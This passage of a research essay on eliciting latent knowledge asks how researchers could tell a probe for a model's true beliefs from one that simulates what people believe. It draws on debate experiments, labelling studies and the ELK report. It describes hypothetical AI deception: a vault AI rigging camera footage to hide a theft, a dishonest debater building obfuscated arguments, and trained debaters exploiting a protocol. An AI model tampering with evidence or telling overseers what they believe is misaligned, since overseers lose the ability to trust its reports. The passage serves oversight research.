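| The diamond is in the vault (a thief took it, and nobody ever finds out) | True | True | False |

The first three labels can rule out a probe for what people currently believe, but not one for what they will eventually believe, because people accept each label once they have it. Only the last statement separates the eventual-belief probe from T, and nobody will ever have a label for that statement.

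Training could lead a model to represent what people will eventually believe. A forecasting model is rewarded for predicting how the organisers will settle each question, and they usually rely on published sources. Suppose they will use the government's count to settle whether a flood killed more than 100 people. If the government hides some of the deaths, the model gets more reward for predicting the official figure than the true one. Most governments' counts are roughly right, so ordinary questions would seldom show whether a probe tracks the truth or what people will eventually believe.

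Records are especially vulnerable to hidden tampering because a competent thief changes them, including the vault's camera footage. Later events, such as the owner trying to sell the diamond, reveal only the tampering that somebody eventually notices. Labels built this way would leave out the most successful deceptions, which are the ones an overseer most needs a probe to detect. Staged thefts, like the one Christiano and colleagues imagined, would add only tricks that people can think of.

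Some questions about the future never get a label either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and asks how well they will do on other kinds, including conditional questions. One example is how an election victory for the Democrats would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Whether they win or lose, nobody will see what the market would have done after the other result. An overseer who wants to know whether an AI's plan is safer than the alternatives faces the same difficulty, because only one plan gets carried out.

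No later event will settle a contested judgement, such as whether a summary of a political dispute is fair. A survey would record what people think of the summary, which H already tracks. A proof would need a formal definition of fairness, and people would disagree about the definition. For some of these questions, the best available label may be the judgement of people who have more time and help from AI (see "Questions settled by people with better help").

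## Questions settled by people with better help

People can judge more questions when they have extra time, inside information or help from an AI assistant. The ELK report considers a series of better and better labellers, and for each one finds a simulator that could match their labels.

### Making the labeller harder to fool

Christiano and colleagues model a person's understanding of the world as a Bayes net. Each point in this network represents a fact, such as where the diamond is, and the arrows show which facts affect which. The vault's predictor has a different network. A human simulator uses the person's network to answer questions.

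The first proposal is the staged theft, in which a trusted operator tampers with the camera and then supplies the label. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A simulator of the observer makes the same mistake, but a simulator that checks for all 100 weaknesses does not.

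This thorough simulator is wrong only when the predictor also fails to detect the trick. The direct translator is wrong in those cases too, so nothing in the training data favours it over the simulator. The two give different answers later, if the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect in its transistors that no person knows about. The person's network doesn't include that effect, so the thorough simulator answers that the diamond is still there.

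The next proposal is to use AI assistants to extend what people know. The assistants would suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the findings. The operator could then learn about the transistor effect and use it in a staged theft. A simulator that made perfect use of today's human knowledge would get that theft wrong. To see how far this approach could go, Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and do their best.

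Christiano and colleagues object that explanations may take too much computation. Training a network to predict how proteins fold could take far less computation than training one that can also explain to people why a particular protein folds as it does. They want a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor. Within that limit, the predictor may learn things that the assistants can't teach anyone. A simulator that applies the best science possible within the limit would then match every label, but would miss a theft that relied on anything beyond that science.

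A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, replaces the assistants' science with a computer search through possible changes to the person's network. The search keeps the change that lets people predict the video best. It might find knowledge that the science would have missed, and labels based on that knowledge would defeat a simulator limited to the science. But people might not be able to use the new network to label anything.

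### When the model's concepts don't match ours

The most predictive network might have no node for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict the camera's picture perfectly but still be unable to label the statement "The diamond is in the vault" as true or false. This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts two people or systems use to describe the world.

Some mismatches are easy to resolve. If the predictor records what is at each position $(x, y, z)$, a translator can look through the positions for the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues worry most about networks whose parts correspond to nothing a person would recognise, even as an abstraction. People would then have to search for a translation, and if they judged candidates by whether their answers looked right, they could end up with a human simulator again.

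The ELK report compares this to receiving the program that runs our own universe. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to write the program, but people who could watch it run might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to familiar objects. Christiano and colleagues think the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it, but they don't have a general procedure for recognising it.

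A language model learns from text about diamonds and robbers, which is some reason to expect it to represent them much as people do. But it could instead learn to use the words only to predict what people would write. It might then have a simple feature for what people would say about the diamond, while its information about where the diamond is would be scattered through the activations in a form no linear probe could read.

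### Why a short list changes the problem

Number the labellers 0, 1, 2 and so on, from the ordinary observer upwards. Let $C_k$ be the set of questions that labeller $k$ can check, and let $H_k$ be a perfect simulator of that labeller. If the model knows the answers to these questions, then

$$C_0 \subset C_1 \subset C_2 \subset \dots \quad \text{and} \quad H_k(x) = T(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } C_k$$

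A question in $C_1$ but not in $C_0$ can rule out $H_0$, but not $H_1$. Each improvement in the labeller enlarges the set of checkable questions, and a simulator of the improved labeller agrees with T on all of them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the ELK report, considers this enough to reject all the proposals. ARC treats research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. One plausible failure, however unlikely, defeats the method. ARC is this strict because it fears that a method that works on AI systems of human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another.

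The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* show how demanding this is. In early 2022, ARC received 197 proposals and paid a total of $274,000 for the best ones. Several people suggested detecting a human simulator by checking whether its internal workings help predict human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was a simulator whose workings are so scrambled that nobody can adapt them for any other purpose. If simulating people is much easier than honestly translating the predictor's knowledge, even the scrambled simulator could be easier, so training might produce it.

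Training a reporter on better labels can create a better simulator, but a new label can't add $H_1$ to a researcher's fixed list of probes for features already present in a frozen model. If the list contains only T and probes for typical and expert opinion, a trusted label on a question that experts get wrong could be enough to identify T.

The model may well lack the stronger simulators, because ordinary text gives it little reason to track what an expert would conclude after a year of work with AI assistants. Training on ratings from people with such assistants would give it one. The researcher must also use the new labels only to choose between the existing probes. Fitting a new probe to them would recreate ARC's problem, because it could produce a combination of features that imitates the new labellers. And the argument depends on the list being short, which Farquhar and colleagues doubt.

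### How often a debate corrects a mistake

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people judging statements about little-known scientific and technological developments.

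One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and decided such flights weren't viable. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 gave three short speeches each, and then chose again.

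Among the 92 judges in this part of the study, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below half partly because the researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. In a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one answer that was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

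An overall accuracy of 57.6% doesn't show whether these labels could settle a disagreement between T and H. If H tracks what the judges believe without help, and T is right, the two disagree exactly where the judges start out wrong. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report for changes of mind correspond to these numbers of judges:

| | Right after the debate | Wrong after the debate | Total |
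|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| Wrong before | 19 | 35 | 54 |
| Total | 53 | 39 | 92 |

Only 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer ended with the right one. The labels on the disputed items are therefore right about 35% of the time, but they would have to be right more than half the time to favour the correct probe. A researcher who trusted the verdicts would tend to choose H.

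More judges would make this worse, because if three independent judges each have a 35% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 28% of the time. Groups of three in the experiment reached 65.3% accuracy when the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, but that figure covers all statements, including those people found easy.

An earlier experiment gave somewhat better results. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4o, could cite sources, and the judges could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the judges corrected about 45% of their initial mistakes. The rate depended heavily on how sure they had been:

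| Confidence in the initial wrong answer | Share corrected after the debate |
|---|---|
| Low (up to 40%) | 61.5% |
| Moderate (40 to 70%) | 50.0% |
| Strong (70% and above) | 33.3% |

The low-confidence group passes the test. But T and H disagree most sharply where people are confidently wrong, and the debates corrected only a third of those mistakes.

Judges' changes of mind may be more useful than their final verdicts. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 35% of the judges who began wrong switched answers, compared with 11% of those who began right. By Bayes' rule, a switch multiplies the odds that the original answer was wrong by about 3.3, while a decision not to switch multiplies them by about 0.72. Suppose T contradicts popular opinion on 20 unrelated statements, one judge hears a debate on each, and seven of the judges switch to T's answer. If the odds were even before the debates,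 they would then be about 70 to 1 that T is right about these statements and popular opinion is wrong.

That calculation needs reliable switching rates for the kind of statement in dispute, and researchers can measure them only on questions whose answers they know. The 11% also comes from four people, so a larger experiment could change the result considerably. These debaters argued sides that the researchers had assigned to them, and a deceptive system might change the rates.

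AI judges are cheaper than people, but they don't reliably benefit from debates. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged whether stronger models had solved programming problems and visual puzzles. A second strong model could criticise each solution. This improved the judge's labels in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Where the critic helped, its first criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

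### Showing people the evidence without the verdict

An assistant can also gather evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people checking sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was more accurate than the people overall, so the researchers focused on 280 sentences where its confidence was low. On these it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone.

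Different groups saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. Seeing only search results and quotations raised people's accuracy to 73.3%. The gain came from sentences the AI had judged correctly, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as without help. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unassisted people on those it had misjudged.

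An assistant built on the probed model will usually give the same verdict as T, so labels from people who defer to it can't test T. These people are like the experts who change their answers after reading a model's argument. People are freer to disagree when the assistant gives them quotations instead, but the selection can still mislead them because the same model chooses the quotations.

When several people saw the evidence for each of these sentences, their majority label was right 84.5% of the time. Accuracy on shared mistakes could be much lower, because this average includes many sentences that people would have judged correctly without the evidence. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and raters did worse when they saw the full output, including the AI's verdict and confidence.

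### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The statements in these experiments were fairly simple. For harder ones, the debaters may have to break a long argument into steps and let the judge examine only a few. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way this can fail. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

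Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it has factors, without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If exactly one is false and the judge checks 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 2%. A program that checks a formal proof avoids this problem because it examines every step.

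The problem first appeared in debates between people. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if the defended answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues for this claim, then repeats the process with claims that support it. Soon the argument contains several false claims, any of which could support the wrong answer, and nobody knows which ones are false.

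A long honest argument can look much the same to the judge. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks is correct, while one debater insists there is a mistake somewhere. The judge's label is then weak evidence of which side is right. Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check, because their confidence rests on concepts learned from long experience. A model's knowledge may be like this too, and a better-informed T would most often differ from H on questions that depend on such knowledge.

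*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy for obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and state whether its probability is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, the estimator can give each a probability of 90%. The prover can't reliably point to a large error, so it gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

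A drawback is that some correct arguments lose as well. The guarantee that an honest prover can win applies only to stable arguments. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some fairly small $\rho$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each could add up to certain failure. The estimator can defeat such an argument even when every step is correct, so the argument's defeat doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

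(The original version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected it.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that if a protocol can use human judgements only by asking for them, the number it needs to find a flawed subclaim grows at least as fast as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, $\rho^d$ is 1,024. Training debaters to follow the rules is also difficult. In the experiments in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the trained agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

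Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can be trustworthy if the argument is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. A researcher choosing between two probes can search a large set of disagreements for a few that have such an argument, whereas an overseer who needs an answer about one particular plan may not have one.

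## Disagreements caused by a poor simulation of people

Better labellers can settle a disagreement because they know more than the people H simulates. Ordinary labellers could also settle one if the model predicts them badly. H is the model's simulation of people, so where the simulation is wrong, H may attribute a mistake to people who don't make it.

In the *When Machines Get It Wrong* survey, only 15.2% of respondents agreed that autistic people have no empathy. But a model that had read hundreds of articles correcting this myth might predict that most people believe it. H would then output "true" and T would output "false", even though a majority vote of ordinary people would probably give the right label.

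### Which mistakes about people are useful

A sharp disagreement between T and H means that the model predicts the labellers will be wrong. If their label is correct, the model has underestimated them. Overestimating them can't produce a useful disagreement.

When a model overestimates people by attributing its own knowledge to them, the mistake hides a disagreement between T and H rather than creating one. Suppose most people would fall for a trick question, but the model predicts that they will get it right. T and H then agree, and the wrong label counts against both equally.

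Exaggerating people's ignorance has the opposite effect, as in the example about empathy. H gives a false answer that the labellers don't give, so their labels match T.

A model can also underestimate the differences between people, and the effect depends on who supplies the labels. If it predicts that a nurse will answer a medical question as the average person would, and the average person is wrong, H will be wrong even when the nurse is right. But if the labeller knows less than the average person, underestimating the differences makes H more likely to agree with T. Exaggerating the differences can also cause disagreements. For example, a model might predict that anyone who distrusts scientists will reject a particular finding, when most such people accept it.

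### How badly H must predict the labellers

Suppose again that people label 9,000 statements with 99% accuracy, and that T is always right. H copies some of the 90 wrong labels and predicts the correct answer for the rest. It may also make new errors on statements that people labelled correctly. T and H disagree only on the copied and new errors. The label matches H on every copied error and T on every new one.

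| The model's picture of the labellers | Errors copied | Errors missed | Errors invented | Labels that conflict with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits them with its own knowledge | 10 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Roughly accurate | 30 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Exaggerates their ignorance | 60 | 30 | 150 | 180 |

T conflicts with 90 labels in every row, and H does worse only in the last one. In the first row, the model predicts just 10 of the 90 human mistakes, but H still conflicts with fewer labels than T because the model never predicts a mistake that people don't make. Labels would identify T only if the model predicted more mistakes that people don't make than mistakes they do, so evidence that models miss human mistakes is not enough.

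The comparison is similar if T makes mistakes too. On a true-or-false statement, T conflicts with the label when exactly one of the two is wrong. If T is wrong at rate $e_T$, the labellers are wrong at rate $e_L$, and their errors are independent, this happens at the rate

$$e_T(1 - e_L) + e_L(1 - e_T) = e_T + e_L - 2e_Te_L$$

Let $s$ be the rate at which H conflicts with the labels. The labels favour T overall if

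$$s > e_T + e_L - 2e_Te_L$$

With $e_T$ at 0.5% and $e_L$ at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.49%, or about 134 of the 9,000 statements. H loses if it mispredicts 2% of the labels, which gives it 180 conflicts, but at 1% it has only 90 and wins, even though it is the wrong probe.

Statements on which both probes conflict with the label add equally to both totals, so comparing the totals shows which probe matches the labels more often where the two disagree. Suppose H has 180 conflicts and T has 134, including 60 that they share. The probes then disagree on 194 statements, and the labels match T on 120 of them and H on 74.

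If H predicted people as well as the model's information allowed, T would not match the labels more often than H where the two disagree. Suppose H always outputs the answer that the model considers more likely to come from the labellers, and the model's probabilities are accurate on these disagreements. The label must then match H on more than half of them. T can match more labels than H only if the model overestimates the chance that the labellers are wrong.

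### Predicting students' mistakes

School exercises are a good place to look for invented errors, because the correct answers are known and the records show what each student did. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) released records of 5,000 students working through mathematics problems. They gave four language models the histories of 500 of these students, each at least 50 problems long, and had them predict whether the student would get a later problem right. The best model was correct 56.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% for predicting success every time.

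Their results also show how often each model predicted a mistake, depending on what the student really did:

| Model | Predicted a mistake when the student was right | Predicted a mistake when the student was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 36.4% | 44.6% |

All four models predicted many mistakes that people did not make. Llama usually predicted success, but it predicted mistakes slightly more often for right answers than for wrong ones. If its rates applied to labellers who are right 99% of the time, H would invent about 1,300 errors in the 9,000 statements and reproduce about 11 real ones, and T would win easily.

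The rates would probably be much lower for careful labellers. These students failed about half of the sampled problems, so predicting failure often was reasonable. The records also count a student as wrong for asking for a hint, even if the student's answer was right.

Predicting which mistake a student will make is harder. In one problem, students have to work out how many batches of spice mix 9 cups of chili powder will make, at three quarters of a cup per batch. The answer is 12, but a student who multiplies 9 by 3 and ignores the rest of the fraction gets 27. When students answered incorrectly, the models predicted their exact answer between 3.7% and 13.5% of the time. On multiple-choice problems, the best model identified the most popular wrong option 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for guessing.

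Other studies suggest that models mostly overestimate students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more than 20 models rate the difficulty of exam questions, including 667 from the American medical licensing exam, each answered by over 300 medical students. The rank correlation between predicted and real difficulty averaged only 0.28, where 1 is a perfect ordering. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The more advanced models' ratings clustered at the easy end. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes the same bias in ten models on a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions.

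Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as a weak student would, but this typically changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on the medical questions fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%, so it was hardly simulating a weak student. If a model's internal simulation of people has the same flaw, H will agree with T on many questions that people get wrong. This would reduce the number of misleading disagreements without adding useful ones. Examples of real students' errors might have helped, but the instructions contained none.

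A model may also fail to predict which facts a particular person knows. In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026), a small fine-tuned model predicted which of 36 questions each participant had answered correctly. Its predictions were less accurate than always guessing the more common outcome would have been.

### Predicting opinions and false beliefs

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) come close to comparing T and H in models' written answers. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would agree. They also put these questions to 2,046 people, with about 23 people rating each statement.

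A model's own answer differed from its prediction of most people's answer about 10% of the time, which would be roughly 440 statements. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of 21 did. Most of the differences were on sayings like this one, which have no correct label. A researcher would have to search the rest for factual statements on which the model wrongly predicted people's answers.

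Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used claims that people can check, such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals." They gave models the profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys and had the models predict how much each person would believe such claims and how willing they would be to share them. The predictions correlated modestly with the real answers. But the models gave too much weight to attitudes and habits, such as trust in science and media use, and largely ignored whom people talked to. A probe with this bias would probably predict that labellers who distrust science believe a particular falsehood even when they reject it.

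Models also exaggerate the influence of group membership. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on an American survey and a survey of values in 63 countries. For some American questions, including confidence in banks, a person's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method, and larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

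Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) seem to have found the reverse in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. The predictions they examined usually varied too little between people, and in their main dataset the predicted spread was typically 63% of the real spread. Both results can be true if a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone in a group but exaggerates the differences between groups.

Ahn and colleagues split each person's answer into the question's average answer and the person's deviation from it. The models' average predictions followed the human averages fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 across 133 questions. But in four datasets, the predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations. Using other people's average answer as the prediction for everyone worked better than the language model in all four datasets.

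Much of what the models missed was predictable in principle, because 61% of the variation in people's deviations was stable when they answered the same questions again about four weeks later. Fuller descriptions of each person helped a little, but fine-tuning two models on human answers made them worse at predicting how individuals differ on particular questions. So a probe meant to track one labeller may mostly track the typical person, and a labeller who knows more than the typical person could then rule the probe out.

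These error rates look far higher than the 1.49% that H needs to exceed. In *Posterior Twins* (2026), five leading models picked the most common human response 74% to 77% of the time on 226 test items. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that a model predicted people's answers to 68 questions with 76% accuracy, while the people themselves repeated their earlier answers 82% of the time.

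But opinions and personal choices are much harder to predict than answers to easy factual questions. If 99% of labels are correct, a model that knows the facts can predict 99% of them by assuming that the labellers are right, without any skill at simulating people. Its failures on surveys are therefore weak evidence of how many errors it would invent here. The model in *Rectification Difficulty* also did worst on questions where people contradicted their own earlier answers. If this holds for factual questions, many of H's conflicts will be on the questions where the labels are least reliable.

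These studies also don't measure H directly, because they tested models' written answers, whereas H reads the activations. The activations might represent people more accurately than the answers suggest.

### Errors that T and the labellers share

The formula for T's conflicts assumes that T's errors are unrelated to the labellers'. In the example with 9,000 statements, T is wrong on 45 and the labellers are wrong on 90. If they are both wrong on $k$ of the same statements, the number of labels that conflict with T is

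$$45 + 90 - 2k$$

If T's errors are independent of the labellers' errors, they coincide less than once on average, which gives the earlier figure of 134 conflicts. If T shares 23 of its 45 errors with the labellers, it has 89 conflicts, one fewer than an H with 90. If it shares all 45, it has 45 conflicts.

Shared errors therefore raise T's score, but only because T matches wrong labels. If H copies the same errors, it also becomes harder to outscore, and the affected statements never appear among the disagreements because T, H and the labels all give the same wrong answer. A researcher can't tell from a high score for T how much of it comes from shared errors.

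On exams, the questions that people find hard and those that models find hard seem to have limited overlap. Li and colleagues found that, of the third of medical questions that were hardest for people, 70.4% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. On each of the four exams they studied, at most 1.3% of questions were easy for people but too hard for most models. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found a difference in the other direction on Japanese quiz questions, where models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people were largely unaffected.

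The overlap could be greater for popular misconceptions that the model has absorbed from its training text.

### Correcting the labels

Wrong labels favour H whenever H reproduces them, just as they favour the human simulator when developers train a reporter. In an appendix to the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues treat this as a secondary problem, partly because they see several ways to remove or tolerate labelling mistakes.

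One option is to use a training method that leans towards honest answers. Such a method would tolerate a few wrong labels, and more if it needed less data. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. Choosing between two finished probes by counting how often each matches the labels has no such margin for error, because the count doesn't lean towards either probe.

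Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising an answer only when the labeller is confident that it is worse than an alternative. An AI critic could point out ways the labeller might be mistaken, and the labeller could then decline to judge. This is easier for the critic than winning a debate, because it only has to raise enough doubt to remove a wrong label, not convince anyone of the right answer. Some good labels will be removed too, but a researcher with thousands of statements can do without them.

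Their last suggestion is to find the few examples that push training towards the simulator, and discard them or relabel them more carefully. These are easy to find when choosing between two probes, because only the disagreements affect the choice. In the "roughly accurate" row of the earlier table, there are 40 disagreements, and the labels favour H by 30 to 10. If specialists re-examined all 40 and corrected 25 of the 30 wrong labels without changing any others, the labels would favour T by 35 to 5.

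The specialists should check every disagreement without knowing which probe gave which answer. If they rechecked only the labels that favoured H, they could make T appear more accurate than H even if it isn't. The procedure also depends on the specialists not sharing the original labellers' misconceptions, so the correct labels at this stage come from better labellers and not from H's poor simulation of people.

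### Disagreements that come from a faulty probe

A disagreement may also arise because a probe misreads the activations. Suppose the model predicts the labellers perfectly, but the probe for H misreads a random 2% of statements. H then conflicts with 180 labels, while a T that is always right conflicts with 90. The researcher picks T, the correct probe, but only because the probe for H was badly fitted. If the probe for T were noisier, the same procedure would pick H.

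To reduce this risk, researchers could fit each probe several times on different statements, reword the disputed statements and read the activations at neighbouring layers. A disagreement that disappears under these changes is probably noise, but one that persists is better evidence, especially if it belongs to a recognisable group, such as myths whose popularity the model overestimates. Researchers could also compare H with a survey of what people believe (see "Choosing between probes without knowing the true answer").

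### As models learn to predict people

A model that simulates people better will invent fewer errors, so this way of identifying T may stop working. The evidence on how quickly that is happening is mixed. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predicted groups' answers to questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the prediction was no better than assuming that people choose every option equally often. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Scores rose steadily with each doubling of model size, and they correlated at 0.94 with scores on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning.

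Even the best models in that study often did worse than the equal-split guess on a dataset about conspiracy beliefs. The researchers suggest that training models to behave well may make it harder for them to simulate such beliefs. This is a promising place to look for disagreements, but the scores don't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated how common these beliefs are, and only overestimating helps.

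Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, found no consistent link between model size and accuracy when eleven models predicted a population's answers without information about individuals. When given that information, larger models generally used it better. Better predictions of individuals sometimes came with worse predictions of the population as a whole, so a model could become less accurate about the public as it got better at simulating a particular labeller.

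Developers also have reasons to improve these predictions deliberately, since a tutoring program has to anticipate students' mistakes. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated examples of faulty reasoning and kept those in which the misconception matched the wrong answer. Training on these examples made models better at simulating students' wrong answers. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) sets a stricter standard: a simulated student should give up a wrong answer only if the teacher's feedback addresses the misconception behind it. A model that met this standard would give H much more accurate information about when people go wrong.

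An accurate H would still be useful for interpreting people's feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped the ball. Training on their approval at face value teaches the robot to put its hand in front of the ball. Developers who know what the people believed can credit the approval to grasping instead.

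In the formal version, each feature of the robot's behaviour, such as grasping, has a value to the evaluator. Let $R$ be the list of these values, $\lambda$ the features that are really present and $\epsilon$ the features that the evaluator believes are present. The evaluator's feedback and the behaviour's real worth are then

$$\text{feedback} = \epsilon \cdot R, \qquad \text{real worth} = \lambda \cdot R$$

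Suppose grasping is worth 5 and is the only feature that matters. When the hand is in front of the ball, $\epsilon$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0, so the feedback is 5 and the real worth is 0. A developer who knows $\epsilon$ can work out that grasping is worth 5, and then reward only real grasps. But if the evaluator believes that every grasp comes with a lift, the developer can learn only the combined value of grasping and lifting from the feedback. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs cover enough different combinations of features.

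They propose building the model of the evaluator's beliefs from a large pretrained model, and H could serve as that model. But the calculation also needs $\lambda$, a record of what really happened, which would have to come from T in cases that people can't check. A developer would therefore have to tell the two probes apart before using them this way, and ordinary labels can help less with that the more accurate H is.

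## Whether a choice made on checkable questions holds on the others

Suppose a researcher finds some disagreements that people can label, and the labels match T. This eliminates H. But a third candidate could pass the same test and still fail on questions that nobody can check, which are the ones the researcher wants to use the probe on.

### A candidate that changes sides

Let $C$ again be the set of checkable questions. The third candidate, G, gives T's answer on questions in $C$ and H's answer on all the others:

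$$G(x) = \begin{cases} T(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } C \\ H(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Statement | T | H | G | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | True | True | True | True |
| Cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis | False | True | False | False |
| The diamond is in the vault (a thief took it and rigged the camera) | False | True | True | None |

The label on the second statement rules out H but not G. Suppose the researcher thinks a probe has a 50% chance of being T, a 40% chance of being H and a 10% chance of being G. If labels rule out H, the chances become 83% for T and 17% for G, and further labels on checkable questions won't change them.

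The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a problem of this form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examined it before a chosen date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examined it before then. Every emerald that people have examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second statement implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2030 are blue.

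Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts from. "Grue" seems contrived to an English speaker because its definition mentions a date. Goodman added a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", and would find "green" contrived. Goodman proposed preferring words that people have already used in many successful predictions.

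For a linear probe, simplicity depends on the model's activations, not on the researcher's vocabulary. If the activations contain a direction for T and none for G, then T is simpler. But G may not be contrived by this measure. One version of G is a probe for what people will eventually believe, which matches every label people ever obtain and fails where the truth never comes out. Another is the thorough simulator in the ELK report.

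### When training can produce it

G is a serious possibility when developers train a reporter freely, because training can build any computation the network has room for, and T and G earn the same reward on every labelled question. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about evaluators who make no mistakes during training describes this situation.

It is less likely when the researcher uses labels only to choose from a fixed list of linear probes, because labels can't add G to the list. A linear probe also has trouble switching between two features. Suppose the activations contain three numbers, each either $+1$ or $-1$: $t$ for whether the model takes the statement to be true, $h$ for whether people would call it true, and $c$ for whether people can check it. The probe outputs "true" if $w_t t + w_h h + w_c c + b$ is positive. To act like G on checkable questions, it must follow $t$ whenever $t$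 and $h$ conflict:

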